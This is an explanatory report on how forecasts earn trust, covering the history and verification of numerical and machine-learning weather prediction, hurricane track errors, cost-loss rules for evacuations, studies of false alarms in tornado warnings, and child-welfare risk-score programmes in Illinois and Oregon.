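The memo suggests that an outside research centre should run the next programme, and names as candidates the RAND Forecasting Initiative and MITRE, a non-profit that works for the government. Both have an interest in the idea. *Intelligence After Next*, a MITRE paper by Stratman, Patel and Scannell, also urges the agencies to adopt a crowd platform. An outside host would solve the problem of who runs the finished system, since IARPA's leaders had ruled out running it themselves. But the ICPM also lacked an office that needed the forecasts for its own work. The memo tries to supply one by proposing to involve bodies such as the National Security Council from the start and to check afterwards whether the forecasts influenced any decisions. Such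 a check could have shown the ICPM's sponsors much earlier how rarely analysts cited it.

AI forecasters have probably caught up with very good human ones on ordinary questions, and they would remove some of the practical obstacles. A language model can answer a new question within minutes without taking up analysts' time. It can also write out its reasons, although those may not be what produced the forecast. But Samotin and colleagues expect AI tools to meet many of the same obstacles as the prediction market. Analysts would still need a reason to cite the forecasts, and policymakers would still need a use for them.

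In 2021 and 2022, the interviewees put the chance that the US government would adopt a crowd-forecasting platform within five to ten years at 74 percent on average. It may be hard to say whether they were right, because the question didn't define adoption. If INFER's public site counts, the government arguably adopted a platform within months, but if adoption means routinely using the forecasts in intelligence reports, it still hadn't done so when the Federation of American Scientists published its memo.

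## How numerical weather prediction built its record

The US weather services set up an office to produce computer weather forecasts in 1954, a year before the first one came out, and kept it going through several years in which the forecasts were of little use. The US intelligence agencies, by contrast, had a forecasting market with a checkable record but no office that wanted to run it.

### From observations to a forecast

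Numerical weather prediction treats the atmosphere as a fluid that obeys known physical laws, such as Newton's second law of motion and the conservation of mass. *Numerical Weather Prediction* (Shuman, 1977) explains the first three of these steps but not the fourth, which came later.

1. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites measure pressure, temperature, wind and humidity at scattered places.
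2. The computer turns these measurements into an estimate of the atmosphere's present state, with a value for each quantity at every point of a regular grid. Modern systems combine the new measurements with the previous forecast for the same moment.
3. The equations give the rate at which each value is changing. The computer assumes that this rate holds for a short interval, such as ten minutes, calculates the new values and starts again from them.
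4. Because nobody can measure the atmosphere perfectly, the computer repeats the whole forecast from slightly different starting points. If the results stay close together, forecasters can be more confident. Meteorologists call such a set of forecasts an ensemble.

*Weather Prediction* (Shuman, 1979) describes an early model with one layer and about 4,000 grid points. A 24-hour forecast took 144 ten-minute steps, each with about 100 instructions per point, or roughly 58 million instructions in all. The computer could carry out 20,000 instructions a second, so the forecast took about 48 minutes. During the First World War, the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson had spent six weeks calculating a six-hour forecast by hand, and the result was wildly wrong.

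### Forecasts that nobody could use

The Weather Bureau, the Air Force and the Navy each provided a third of the money and staff for the new Joint Numerical Weather Prediction Unit. It issued its first operational forecast in May 1955, using the most sophisticated model of the time, which divided the atmosphere into three levels. The results were "very disappointing and not usable by forecasters", according to *Our History* from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the weather service's parent agency.

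According to *The Development and Success of NCEP's Global Forecast System* (White, Yang and Tallapragada, 2018), the unit next switched to a two-level model, which also failed, and then to a single-layer model. That failed too at first, but it was simple enough for the staff to find out what was wrong. By 1958 they had improved its mathematics and the way it estimated the starting state, and its forecasts were useful.

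A sponsor who judged the project on its first two years would have cancelled it, which is the "hot stove" mistake that Hogarth and colleagues describe. The project probably survived partly because forecasters kept making their own forecasts by hand, so the computer's failures cost money but did not mislead the public. Running the model every day also helped. According to NOAA's *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction*, the daily schedule pushed the unit to find and fix problems quickly.

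Geelhart writes in *Numerical Weather Prediction*, a weather service history, that by 1960 some of the computer's products were better than the manual ones. Forecasters remained sceptical for some time because, although the model was good at predicting winds several kilometres up, it was hard to work out the weather at ground level from them.

### The S1 score

For decades the main measure of progress was the S1 score, which Teweles and Wobus devised in 1954. It measures how well a forecast predicted the differences in pressure between neighbouring points on a map, because those differences largely determine the wind. If $\Delta_f$ is the forecast difference for a pair of points and $\Delta_o$ is the observed one, then

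$$S_1 = 100 \times \frac{\sum |\Delta_f - \Delta_o|}{\sum \max(|\Delta_f|, |\Delta_o|)}$$

and lower is better. Suppose the observed differences for three pairs of points are 8, 4 and 6, and the forecast ones are 6, 5 and 3. The errors add up to 6 and the larger values to 19, so the score is about 32. Meteorologists regarded 20 as virtually perfect and 70 as worthless, and Shuman converts the score into a percentage of skill with the formula $2 \times (70 - S_1)$. The invented forecast has a skill of about 77 percent.

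By this measure, the skill of 36-hour forecasts for about 5.6 km above North America rose from about 30 to 60 percent in the first twenty years, which implies that the S1 score fell from about 55 to 40. By the end of that period, such forecasts stayed useful for about six days, up from three. By 2018, the 36-hour forecasts were better than the level that counted as perfect in 1954, and the 72-hour forecasts had reached it. White and colleagues attribute this to computer analyses being more precise than the old hand-drawn maps.

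The public cares more about rain than about pressure at 5.6 km, and the record on rain was less impressive. Forecasts of how much rain would fall improved sharply around 1960, when the service created a specialised group of meteorologists to interpret the computer's output, but then hardly improved for fifteen years. A tool can have an excellent record on the measure its builders follow most closely and a mediocre one on what its users want to know.

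### Why the record was visible

The weather service had scores for its pressure maps going back to 1947 (Hirano 1992, *The National Meteorological Center's historical 36- (30-) hour S1 score record*), so it could compare the computer with the people who had done the job before. It continued to compare them. *Skill of Medium Range Forecasts* (Hughes 1990) charts the skill of "man and machine" forecasts for three to ten days ahead, and Hughes planned to update the charts every February.

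New models also had to compete with old ones. In 1977 the service had three candidates to replace one of its main models. It planned to run them on the same selected cases, pick one, and then test it extensively against the model in use. National centres also competed, and *Maturity of Operational Numerical Weather Prediction* argues that friendly competition and shared information brought improvements faster than any centre could have managed alone. Forecasters' trust in the models evidently did not depend on publicity, since the paper also observes that the gains came too steadily for the media and the public to notice them clearly.

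The National Hurricane Center, which issues the official US forecasts of tropical storms, has one of the most open records. Every six hours it predicts each storm's position and strength at eight times up to five days ahead. After the season it compares every prediction with the "best track", its final reconstruction of where the storm went and how strong it was. The best track involves some judgement, since analysts smooth out brief wobbles, but the disagreement is usually only a few miles. The centre publishes a database of individual forecast errors going back to 1970. It also has annual accuracy targets under a 1993 federal law. In 2025 the target for average error in Atlantic storm positions 48 hours ahead was 52 nautical miles, and the centre reported a narrow miss at 53.4.

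Raw errors can mislead, because some years' storms are harder to predict. The centre therefore compares its errors with those of a very simple model that uses only the storm's recent behaviour and the history of past storms. If $e_b$ is the baseline's error and $e_f$ the forecast's, then

$$\text{skill} = 100 \times \frac{e_b - e_f}{e_b}$$

The 2025 Atlantic season shows why forecast errors need to be compared with a baseline. *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the average error in predicting a storm's maximum wind five days ahead as 20.4 knots, up from 13.6 over the previous five years. The baseline's error rose more, from 19.9 to 37.8 knots, so the forecasters' skill increased from 32 to 46 percent.

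### How forecasters came to rely on the computer

By 1979 the national centre was sending about 500 charts a day to forecasters around the country, and computers produced over 85 percent of them without human changes. The forecasters used the charts as guidance and issued their own forecasts to the public.

In the 1970s the service began to use statistics to translate a model's output into local weather, such as a town's minimum temperature or its chance of rain. It compared the model's past predictions with what had happened and derived equations relating the two. If the model had usually been four degrees too cold in a certain valley on clear nights, the equation corrected for it. This solved much of the problem that had made forecasters sceptical around 1960.

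White and colleagues mention a sign of how much forecasters had come to depend on the models. When a faster computer delivered the forecasts earlier, forecasters got used to the new time and did not want to go back to the old one, even for a better model that took longer to run.

In 1977 Leonard Snellman, a weather service scientist, warned that forecasters were giving up meteorology and merely passing on what the computer produced, which he called "meteorological cancer". A forecaster who does this scores exactly as well as the model and repeats its worst mistakes. Unlike most agencies that use risk scores, the weather service can detect the problem, because it routinely compares its forecasters' accuracy with that of the guidance they received.

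Whether human forecasters improve on the models depends on the task. According to NOAA's history, written when computers were much slower, human interpretation added a consistent amount of accuracy throughout the period it covers. That is no longer true of hurricane tracks. From 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic track forecasts were about as accurate as the best averages of several models, which require no forecaster.

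Forecasters' track forecasts still changed less from one update to the next, which makes them easier to plan around. Forecasters were also better than the models at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. But the averages had matched them on the main measure before any machine-learning model became part of the official forecasting process.

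### Models that learn from past weather

A machine-learning weather model learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to lead to the next, then steps forward from the present state instead of solving the physical equations. Such models mostly still depend on physics-based systems for both the historical data they learn from and the estimate of current conditions they start from, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, is an intergovernmental organisation whose physics-based model has long been among the best.

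ECMWF began running its own machine-learning model, the AIFS, alongside its physics-based one on 25 February 2025. ECMWF (2025) said that the AIFS did better than the physics-based model on many measures, including the tracks of tropical storms, with gains of 20 percent at best, and used about a thousandth of the energy. An ensemble of 51 forecasts followed on 1 July. ECMWF also runs rival models every day, including Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, and publishes their scores so that anyone can compare them with its own.

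ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) reports that NOAA, in the United States, launched three AI-based systems on 17 December 2025. The first produces a single global forecast with up to 99.7 percent less computing than the traditional model. The second is an ensemble, and the third combines it with the physics-based ensemble. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that the combined system consistently did better than either ensemble alone in initial tests. This makes sense because averaging two methods that make different kinds of error can partly cancel their mistakes.

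The National Hurricane Center had the most detailed evidence. It worked with Google DeepMind on a hurricane model and used the model in real time during the 2025 season. The table shows average errors in forecast positions of Atlantic storms, in nautical miles, for cases where all the forecasts were available.

| Forecast | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 88.8 | 191.0 | 293.5 | 428.8 |
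| US physics-based model | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 362.3 |
| European physics-based model | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 174.5 |
| Corrected average of several models | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 162.4 |
| DeepMind | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
| Number of cases | 170 | 135 | 103 | 59 |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind "slightly outperformed" the official forecast up to 72 hours, but its errors were 15 to 18 percent smaller than the official forecast's from 24 to 72 hours. At five days the official forecast was a little better. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's advantage came at longer lead times, with errors 6 to 27 percent smaller from two to five days ahead.

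One season is a small sample, and its 103 Atlantic cases at 72 hours come from about 11 storms, so they are far from independent. But the result has held up so far. From the start of the 2026 season to 6 September, DeepMind's track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30 percent at five days, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center, and cover the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific.

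### Storm strength and rare extremes

Machine-learning models have had more trouble with intensity, the strength of a storm's winds. In the 2025 season the European AI model predicted it less accurately than simple climatology did. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the error to a third when developers applied it to 2025's storms. The correction covered only the single forecast, and Local 10 advised caution about the ensemble for the rest of the 2026 season. DeepMind's forecasts have roughly matched the official ones on intensity. The best performer in 2026 was the corrected average of several models, which gives more weight to models with better records, as the Good Judgment Project did with its volunteers.

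Part of the difficulty comes from how developers train these models. Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, note that the first generation tended to produce overly smooth forecasts. Training a model to minimise its average squared error encourages this. Suppose a storm will bring winds 60 knots above normal to either town A or town B, with equal chances. Forecasting 30 knots above normal for both towns gives a total squared error of 1,800 either way. Forecasting 60 for one town and nothing for the other gives 0 half the time and 7,200 the other half, an average of 3,600. The blurred forecast has the lower average error, although it describes a storm that will not occur.

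Extremes are also rare in the historical data, so a model that learns only from the past has few examples of them, though it will not necessarily forecast them badly. Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica as a Category 5 storm in October 2025, was hard to forecast, but DeepMind's track for it was as good as the official one or slightly better, according to slides from the National Hurricane Center. Each season has only a few storms like Melissa, so evidence about the rarest events will accumulate much more slowly than evidence about average performance.

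### Whether trust came faster this time

The first computer weather forecast was made in 1950, and the first useful operational ones came eight years later. Machine-learning models began to rival physics-based ones around 2022, and ECMWF was running its own operationally within about three years. The Hurricane Center adopted AI guidance faster still. In June 2025 its director told FOX Weather that this would be the year to "take in and evaluate" it, and by the end of the season forecasters were using it when preparing official forecasts.

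The comparison favours the recent models, because much of the delay in the 1950s came from bad forecasts, not from distrust of good ones. The new models were already accurate when the centres adopted them. The centres could also confirm this quickly, because they had archives of past weather, agreed scores and physics-based models for comparison, none of which depended on the new technology. A model that produces a forecast with little computing can be tested on several past seasons before anyone relies on it, if its developers kept those seasons out of its training data. ECMWF's member states and users welcomed the information it published on the AIFS's scores and characteristics as helpful for building trust.

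So far, forecasters have added the new models to the old ones. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett describes 2024 and 2025 as a period of "learning and building trust" and gives a "resounding" no to the idea that AI will replace human forecasters. He also says that the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model. According to his own centre's tables, this was not true for storm tracks in 2025, although official forecasts had a better record than the individual physics-based models over the previous few years.

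Forecasters could usually see DeepMind's track before issuing their own in 2025, and their errors were still larger at most ranges, so they were not simply copying it. Some of the gap may come from giving DeepMind's track too little weight, as participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments did with an algorithm's advice. The centre also deliberately gives up a little accuracy for steadier forecasts, since officials may have to decide on an evacuation between one update and the next. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind had the smaller track errors overall, but its predictions jumped about while the official forecast moved gradually east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

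## How emergency managers and officials use weather forecasts

Weather forecasts have one of the best-documented records of any advice that governments receive, but the officials who prepare for floods and order evacuations still check them against other evidence, then have to consider what acting on them would cost and whether the law allows it.

### What emergency managers do with a forecast

Local emergency managers turn forecasts into advice about particular streets. Hoss and Fischbeck (2016) interviewed 17 of them in river towns for *Increasing the Value of Uncertain Weather and River Forecasts for Emergency Managers*. The managers worked out what a predicted water level would mean for the local terrain and suggested how people should prepare. They also used their contacts and reputation to get people to act. More accurate forecasts would make this work easier but would not replace it.

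The river forecasts emergency managers received were not very accurate. Hoss (2013), in *Uncertainty in River Forecasts and Implications for Emergency Management*, reports that the weather service's daily forecasts gave a single expected water level for each of the next four days. They could be wrong by several feet. They tended to be too low, especially at longer lead times, and their uncertainty had not shrunk in decades.

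*Uncertainty in River Forecasts*, a thesis that combines interviews with a survey, reports that emergency managers regard uncertainty as unavoidable and gather as much information as they can. They say they rely more on radar than on river forecasts when making decisions. This fits the theory of feedback, because radar shows rain that is already falling and managers can quickly check it against reports from the ground.

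Emergency managers need forecasts when they speak to the public, because a forecast is the official account of the situation. A manager may therefore repeat a forecast in every briefing without having relied on it much. Some bail judges use risk scores similarly, citing them in court to explain decisions they have already made.

Experience does not guarantee that emergency managers will interpret a forecast well. In *How emergency managers (mis?)interpret forecasts*, Wernstedt, Roberts and colleagues gave county emergency managers across the United States hypothetical climate, flood and weather scenarios. Even those with substantial experience took shortcuts in their decisions. A county has few serious floods, so its manager gets little practice at the most important decisions.

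### Forecasters who advise officials directly

The US National Weather Service has its forecasters explain the weather to officials in person, which it calls "impact-based decision support". *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Commerce Department's inspector general, describes this as advice and interpretation that forecasters give directly to "core partners" such as emergency managers, public safety officers and the media. In a major emergency, a forecaster may work inside the local operations centre.

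This could build trust in ways that a published accuracy score cannot. A manager can ask how bad the worst case might be, and the forecaster can learn which river level floods the only road to a hospital. They may also find it easier to speak frankly during a storm if they already know each other. Many officials in earlier studies wanted to know who had produced a risk score or a crowd forecast, and emergency managers can meet the forecaster in person.

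The weather service has measured its forecasts far more carefully than the help it gives people in using them, and there is little evidence on whether that help works. Bewley and colleagues found that the service's parent agency, NOAA, does not assess whether its risk communication for tornado watches and warnings is effective. They recommended studying how decision support affects what the public does, and NOAA is working on their recommendations.

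### When a forecast justifies an evacuation

An official who completely trusts a forecast should still sometimes not act on it. Under the cost-loss rule from the embassy example, officials should evacuate an area only if the chance of the event is above the cost of evacuating divided by the loss that evacuating would avoid. Suppose a storm surge threatens a coastal district. Evacuation would cost $20 million in transport, shelters and lost business. If the surge came and everyone had stayed, the harm would be equivalent to $150 million. Evacuation would avoid only $100 million of this, because the buildings would still flood and some people would refuse to leave. The district should evacuate if the chance of a surge is above 20 percent. An official who divided by the full $150 million would get a threshold of 13 percent and order evacuations too often.

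Suppose an evacuation costs $20 million and avoids $100 million in harm if a storm surge comes. Ordering one is then worthwhile on average when the chance of a surge is above 20 percent. If the forecast is 15 percent, the official should let people stay. If forecasts are well calibrated, a surge will still come in about 15 of every 100 such storms, and each time the official will seem to have ignored a good forecast. If the forecast is 30 percent, the official should order people out, although no surge will come in about 70 of every 100 such storms. Those 100 evacuations would cost $2 billion and avoid about $3 billion in harm, so the policy is worthwhile even though most of the orders will look like mistakes.

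The threshold also varies from place to place. A riverside campsite that can move its guests for $5,000 and avoid a $1 million loss should act when the forecast probability reaches 0.5 percent. A hospital where moving frail patients would do the equivalent of $8 million in harm but avoid $20 million should wait until it reaches 40 percent. If the forecast is 15 percent, the campsite should close and the hospital should stay open. Different responses to the same forecast therefore do not show that one manager trusts it less.

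Timing makes the decision to evacuate harder, because forecasts usually improve as a storm approaches while the time to leave runs out. Suppose evacuating today would cost $20 million and prevent $100 million in harm if a surge comes. The chance of a surge is 30 percent today, and tomorrow's forecast will be either 60 percent or zero, with equal chances. Evacuating today gains 0.3 × 100 − 20 = $10 million on average. Waiting saves the cost of a needless evacuation half the time, but a later evacuation prevents less harm because some people won't get out.

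- If a later evacuation would still avoid $80 million, waiting gains 0.5 × (0.6 × 80 − 20) = $14 million, so the official should wait.
- If it would avoid only $50 million, waiting gains 0.5 × (0.6 × 50 − 20) = $5 million, so the official should evacuate today.

Waiting may therefore be right for a village that can empty in two hours but wrong for a large city. The rule also assumes that the official counts only the public's costs and losses. An official who expects more blame for a needless evacuation than for failing to evacuate before a flood will wait longer than the rule implies.

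### Two storms in Louisiana

As Tropical Storm Gordon approached in 2018, Louisiana officials acted on the forecast by declaring an emergency, calling out the National Guard, and closing schools and courthouses. The storm then turned east and left the state unharmed, according to Hardy's newspaper report *People will only tolerate so many false alarms*. Scientists and officials told Hardy that such false alarms come with a robust emergency system.

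Under the cost-loss rule, a fairly small chance of a damaging storm could justify closing schools for a day or two, because that costs far less than emptying a city. To judge whether officials were right about Gordon, we would need to know the probability they had when they decided, which we can't infer from the storm's later path.

According to LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, the weather service predicted almost exactly where Hurricane Katrina would come ashore in 2005, nearly two and a half days ahead, and more than 1,800 people died. The US House committee that investigated the disaster concluded in 2006 that the governor and the mayor had adequate warning 56 hours before landfall, but New Orleans delayed its mandatory evacuation order until 19 hours before.

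To explain the delay, the mayor told a local newspaper that his lawyers were checking whether he could make the evacuation mandatory, since the city might be liable for closing hotels and other businesses. He may have had other reasons, but doubt about the forecast does not seem to explain the delay, because he had already urged people to leave voluntarily. A more precise forecast or a longer record of accuracy would not have settled the legal question, which a lawyer could have answered months before the storm.

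LeClerc argues that in many recent disasters people died because those at risk made poor decisions, not because the forecasts were wrong. This leaves out the late evacuation order in New Orleans and the many residents there who had no car, but it describes other storms better. When Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in 2008, 40 percent of residents did not follow mandatory evacuation orders, despite a warning of "certain death". In some low-lying parts of New York, about two-thirds of residents stayed through Superstorm Sandy in 2012.

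If fewer people will leave, an evacuation avoids less harm, which also changes the official's calculation. In the invented district, if the avoidable loss fell from $100 million to $75 million and the cost stayed the same, the threshold would rise from 20 to 27 percent. After Gordon, some of the people Hardy interviewed worried that residents would stop taking warnings seriously, and a meteorologist told him, "People think they're getting over-warned."

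### Whether false alarms make people ignore tornado warnings

Researchers use the term "cry wolf" effect for the worry that false alarms make people less likely to heed later warnings. Tornado warnings are a good place to study it, because about three-quarters of US warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force.

Four research teams have looked for the false-alarm effect in different ways. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties in parts of the country with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that prove false. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, surveyed residents of one region about a hypothetical warning. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned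 804 people soon after 17 real tornadoes or warnings and asked what they had done. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, used four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States.

| Study | Effect of the area's actual false-alarm ratio | Effect of how often residents think false alarms happen |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | One standard deviation higher goes with 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries | Not measured |
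| Ripberger and colleagues | Helps to shape residents' impressions of accuracy | People who think the system is inaccurate trust the weather service less and are less willing to act |
| Trainor and colleagues | People in areas with a higher ratio are less likely to act | None found |
| Lim and colleagues | None found | People who think false alarms are common are more likely to act |

The casualty figures are the most worrying, but Simmons and Sutter could not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms may also have other features that make tornadoes deadlier, and a regression can control only for the features researchers measured.

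Trainor and colleagues come closest to filling this gap, because they asked about real behaviour. Their regression implies that, among people who either took shelter or did nothing, if 50 in 100 took shelter in one county, only about 38 in 100 would in a county with a false-alarm ratio 10 percentage points higher.

However, the false-alarm ratio is a county figure, so the 804 interviews provide at most 17 different values of it, and a few unusual places could have produced the result. The ratio also covers the year of the event, and two of the 17 events were false alarms, where people may have done less because no tornado came. Only 11 percent of the households in the sample took part, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution.

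It is also strange that people would respond to a false alarm ratio they do not seem to know. Asked how often false alarms happened in their area, 65 percent of people answered 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), although more than half of the warnings in most areas had been false. Lim and colleagues also found that residents thought warnings were more accurate than they were. One reason may be that nobody officially tells the public when a warning was false.

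People mean different things by "false alarm." In Trainor and colleagues' interviews, 41 percent described it as a reasonable warning of something that did not happen, 35 percent as a warning without good cause, and 7 percent as a siren test or a malfunction. Someone who sees rotating clouds pass overhead may not consider the warning a false alarm.

It is unclear from the evidence whether false alarms lead to more deaths. A modest effect is plausible, but Lim and colleagues, who had the larger sample, found none. Research on hurricanes is more reassuring. LeClerc cites a 1991 analysis in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily said they would leave again.

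The weather service has meanwhile moved towards fewer false alarms. In 2017, The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that forecasters' skill had not changed but that they had raised their threshold for issuing warnings, so they missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that the change had merit because tornadoes were more likely to kill people in places with many false alarms.

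The service's scores show the same trade-off. It aims for no more than 71 percent of its tornado warnings to be false alarms, and Bewley and colleagues found that it had met this target in 9 of 12 years. But it had consistently missed its targets of giving 13 minutes' notice and having warnings in place for at least 72 percent of an average tornado's length. NOAA has no official measure of whether its tornado programme reduces deaths or economic losses, so it can't tell which of these targets matters more.

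### Raising the threshold or stating the probability

LeClerc tested in a laboratory whether it is better to issue fewer warnings or to tell people the odds. Students played road managers who decided each night whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freezing night cost $5,000, so the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 percent. A computer gave advice over 60 nights, 18 of which were freezing, and different groups got advice based on different thresholds. The last two columns of the table are calculated from his figures.

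| Computer advised salting if the chance of freezing was at least | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Total cost of following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 |

The best possible advice gave a false alarm nearly two-thirds of the time. Students tended to trust the advice more as the threshold rose, although following the advice with the fewest false alarms would have cost them the most. An agency that judges its warnings by public trust could therefore warn too rarely.

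Telling students the probability worked better than raising the threshold. Among students whose advice used the 20 percent threshold, those who also saw the probability followed the advice more closely. Their decisions had an expected cost of $991 a night, compared with $1,050 for students who saw only the advice and $920 for perfect decisions. Their trust was also higher, at 2.8 versus 2.4 on a six-point scale, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 percent had no statistically significant effect, but with only 73 people, that comparison could have missed a modest effect.

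LeClerc and Joslyn later published this research as a journal article, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015). LeClerc also reports an earlier experiment in which some students saw a run of poor forecasts before a run of good ones, and their trust did not recover when the forecasts improved.

Giving people probabilities can discourage them from taking worthwhile precautions, which matters for evacuations. In the earlier experiment, salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 17 percent. When the chance was between 17 and 23 percent, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a predicted temperature. They probably thought a one-in-five chance was too small to act on. A resident who hears of a 20 percent chance of a deadly surge may think the same.

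Adding advice to the probability helped with this problem. Students who saw both made the wrong choice 34 percent of the time, against 41 percent for students who saw only a temperature. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate*, found something similar in a game where 240 students repeatedly chose between paying a fixed cost and risking a larger loss. Probabilities were better than plain recommendations at getting students to depart from their usual choice, as an evacuation requires. Recommendations were better at getting them to stick with it, but were more prone to the cry-wolf effect. Giving students both kept most of the benefits of each. A follow-up experiment found little evidence that explaining how the recommendations were made could replace stating the probability.

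The participants in these games were students with only small sums at stake, but experiments on tornado warnings had similar results. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* reports that people understood the danger better and had more trust when a warning gave the chance of a tornado than when it only outlined an area on a map. Colour-coding the map caused several misunderstandings.

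In a conference abstract, Boucher describes how the weather service has begun to give emergency managers a range of possible impacts, each with its probability, instead of a single forecast. Boucher says this makes responses quicker and better informed, though that is the service's own claim. The laboratory results suggest that managers would also benefit from a recommendation. A forecaster could not write a good one alone, because the right threshold for acting depends on what acting would cost the county and how much harm it would avoid, which the manager is better placed to know.

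## Case reports of agencies adopting and abandoning algorithms

The head of a child-welfare department chooses whether to buy a risk score and when to stop using it, whereas emergency managers do not choose which models the weather service runs. Journalists and official inquiries have described several decisions to adopt or abandon such scores in enough detail to ask whether anyone checked the tool's track record first.

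These cases are a biased sample. Suppose 10 of every 100 agencies with a new tool run into serious trouble, and reporters write about half of those but only one in 20 of the others. Readers will see about five failures and four or five successes, and may conclude that half of all tools fail. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 238* records that Oregon stopped using a child-welfare tool, but nobody files an incident report about a county where a similar tool causes no trouble. So the cases can show how agencies made their decisions, but not how often tools fail.

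### Illinois and a record from Florida

The Illinois Department of Children and Family Services hired two Florida organisations, the nonprofit Eckerd and the software company Mindshare, to identify children at risk of death or severe injury. Eckerd had already worked in Hillsborough County, Florida, and its contract papers described the results there as "remarkable", according to Chicago Tribune reports that Miller (2017) quotes in *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program*.

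Nine children in Hillsborough died from maltreatment between 2009 and 2011. Lindert (2016), in *The Heroin Epidemic and Parental Substance Abuse*, told Congress on Eckerd's behalf that no child in Eckerd's care there died from maltreatment in the three years after the programme started. Two years earlier, an Eckerd executive had said, "The outcomes speak for themselves" (WUSF, 2014).

This was weak evidence for the software. Florida brought Eckerd in because the county had just had an unusually high number of deaths, and such numbers usually fall afterwards. If the county's normal rate was one such death every two years, it would go three years without any about 22 percent of the time. Eckerd also made many other changes, including reviewing all 1,500 open cases and coaching caseworkers. A state official counted the period without killings from July 2012, when Eckerd took over, although the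 programme did not start until January 2013.

Four infants died in the county in 2015, but Eckerd's total excluded two because they died while the sheriff's office was still investigating and the other two because investigators did not confirm abuse or neglect. In May 2016, Eckerd was already taking the programme to Illinois and four other states, although an independent evaluation was still under way.

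In Illinois, the software scored children from 1 to 100. It gave more than 4,100 of them at least a 90 percent probability of death or severe injury within two years, and 369 a probability of 100 percent. If these probabilities had been accurate, at least about 3,700 of the 4,100 would have died or suffered severe injuries. The alerts overwhelmed caseworkers, while some children who later died had received no high score, including 17-month-old Semaj Crosby, whose family the department had investigated at least ten times.

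The department's director, Beverly Walker, ended the $366,000 programme in December 2017 because it "didn't seem to be predicting much", the Associated Press (2017) reported. The nonprofit, by then called Eckerd Connects, replied in its *Response to Chicago Tribune Story* that the scores measured how closely a case resembled past deaths and severe injuries, and that the wording on the state's screens had been confusing. It also blamed errors in the state's data.

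Walker may have been right, but missed deaths and false alarms do not prove it, because a useful tool would also have produced both. Eckerd put the total at more than 150,000 cases. Suppose that 60 of 150,000 children came to severe harm and that 20 of them were among the 4,100 with the highest scores. Those 4,100 would be about 18 times as likely to come to severe harm as the rest, yet the tool would still miss 40 children and raise 4,080 false alarms. The department needed to compare the rates of harm in the two groups, and the reports of its decision do not mention this comparison. Seven other states were still using versions of the programme, according to Eckerd.

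The Chronicle of Social Change's *Illinois Drops Rapid Safety Feedback Predictive Analytics Tool* adds a reason for dropping the tool that is unrelated to its accuracy. Walker's predecessor had awarded the contract without competitive bidding and resigned in June 2017 amid controversy over contracts for his former associates.

### Oregon's unpublished analysis

Oregon tested its tool more carefully before using it. Its Department of Human Services modelled the tool, Safety at Screening, on the AFST. The tool gave each child two scores from 1 to 4. One estimated the chance of removal from home within two years if the department investigated, and the other estimated the chance of a later investigation if it did not. In a 2019 report, the department applied the removal score to 144,166 children from past child welfare reports.

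| Removal score | Share of children | Investigated at the time | Removed from home within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 67% | 55% |
| 3 | 21% | 55% | 16% |
| 2 | 61% | 47% | 3% |
| 1 | 15% | 34% | 1% |

Without the tool, screeners had dismissed the reports of a third of the children in the highest-risk group, and 40 percent of those children were later removed from their homes. Removal reflects officials' decisions as well as danger, but these figures suggest that the tool could have helped screeners.

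The designers also tried to make the tool's errors more equal across four racial and ethnic groups. Among children who were not removed, the share wrongly rated high-risk had ranged from 15 percent in one group to 34 percent in another. Setting a separate cut-off for each group narrowed the range to 20–27 percent, and overall accuracy fell only from 81 to 79 percent.

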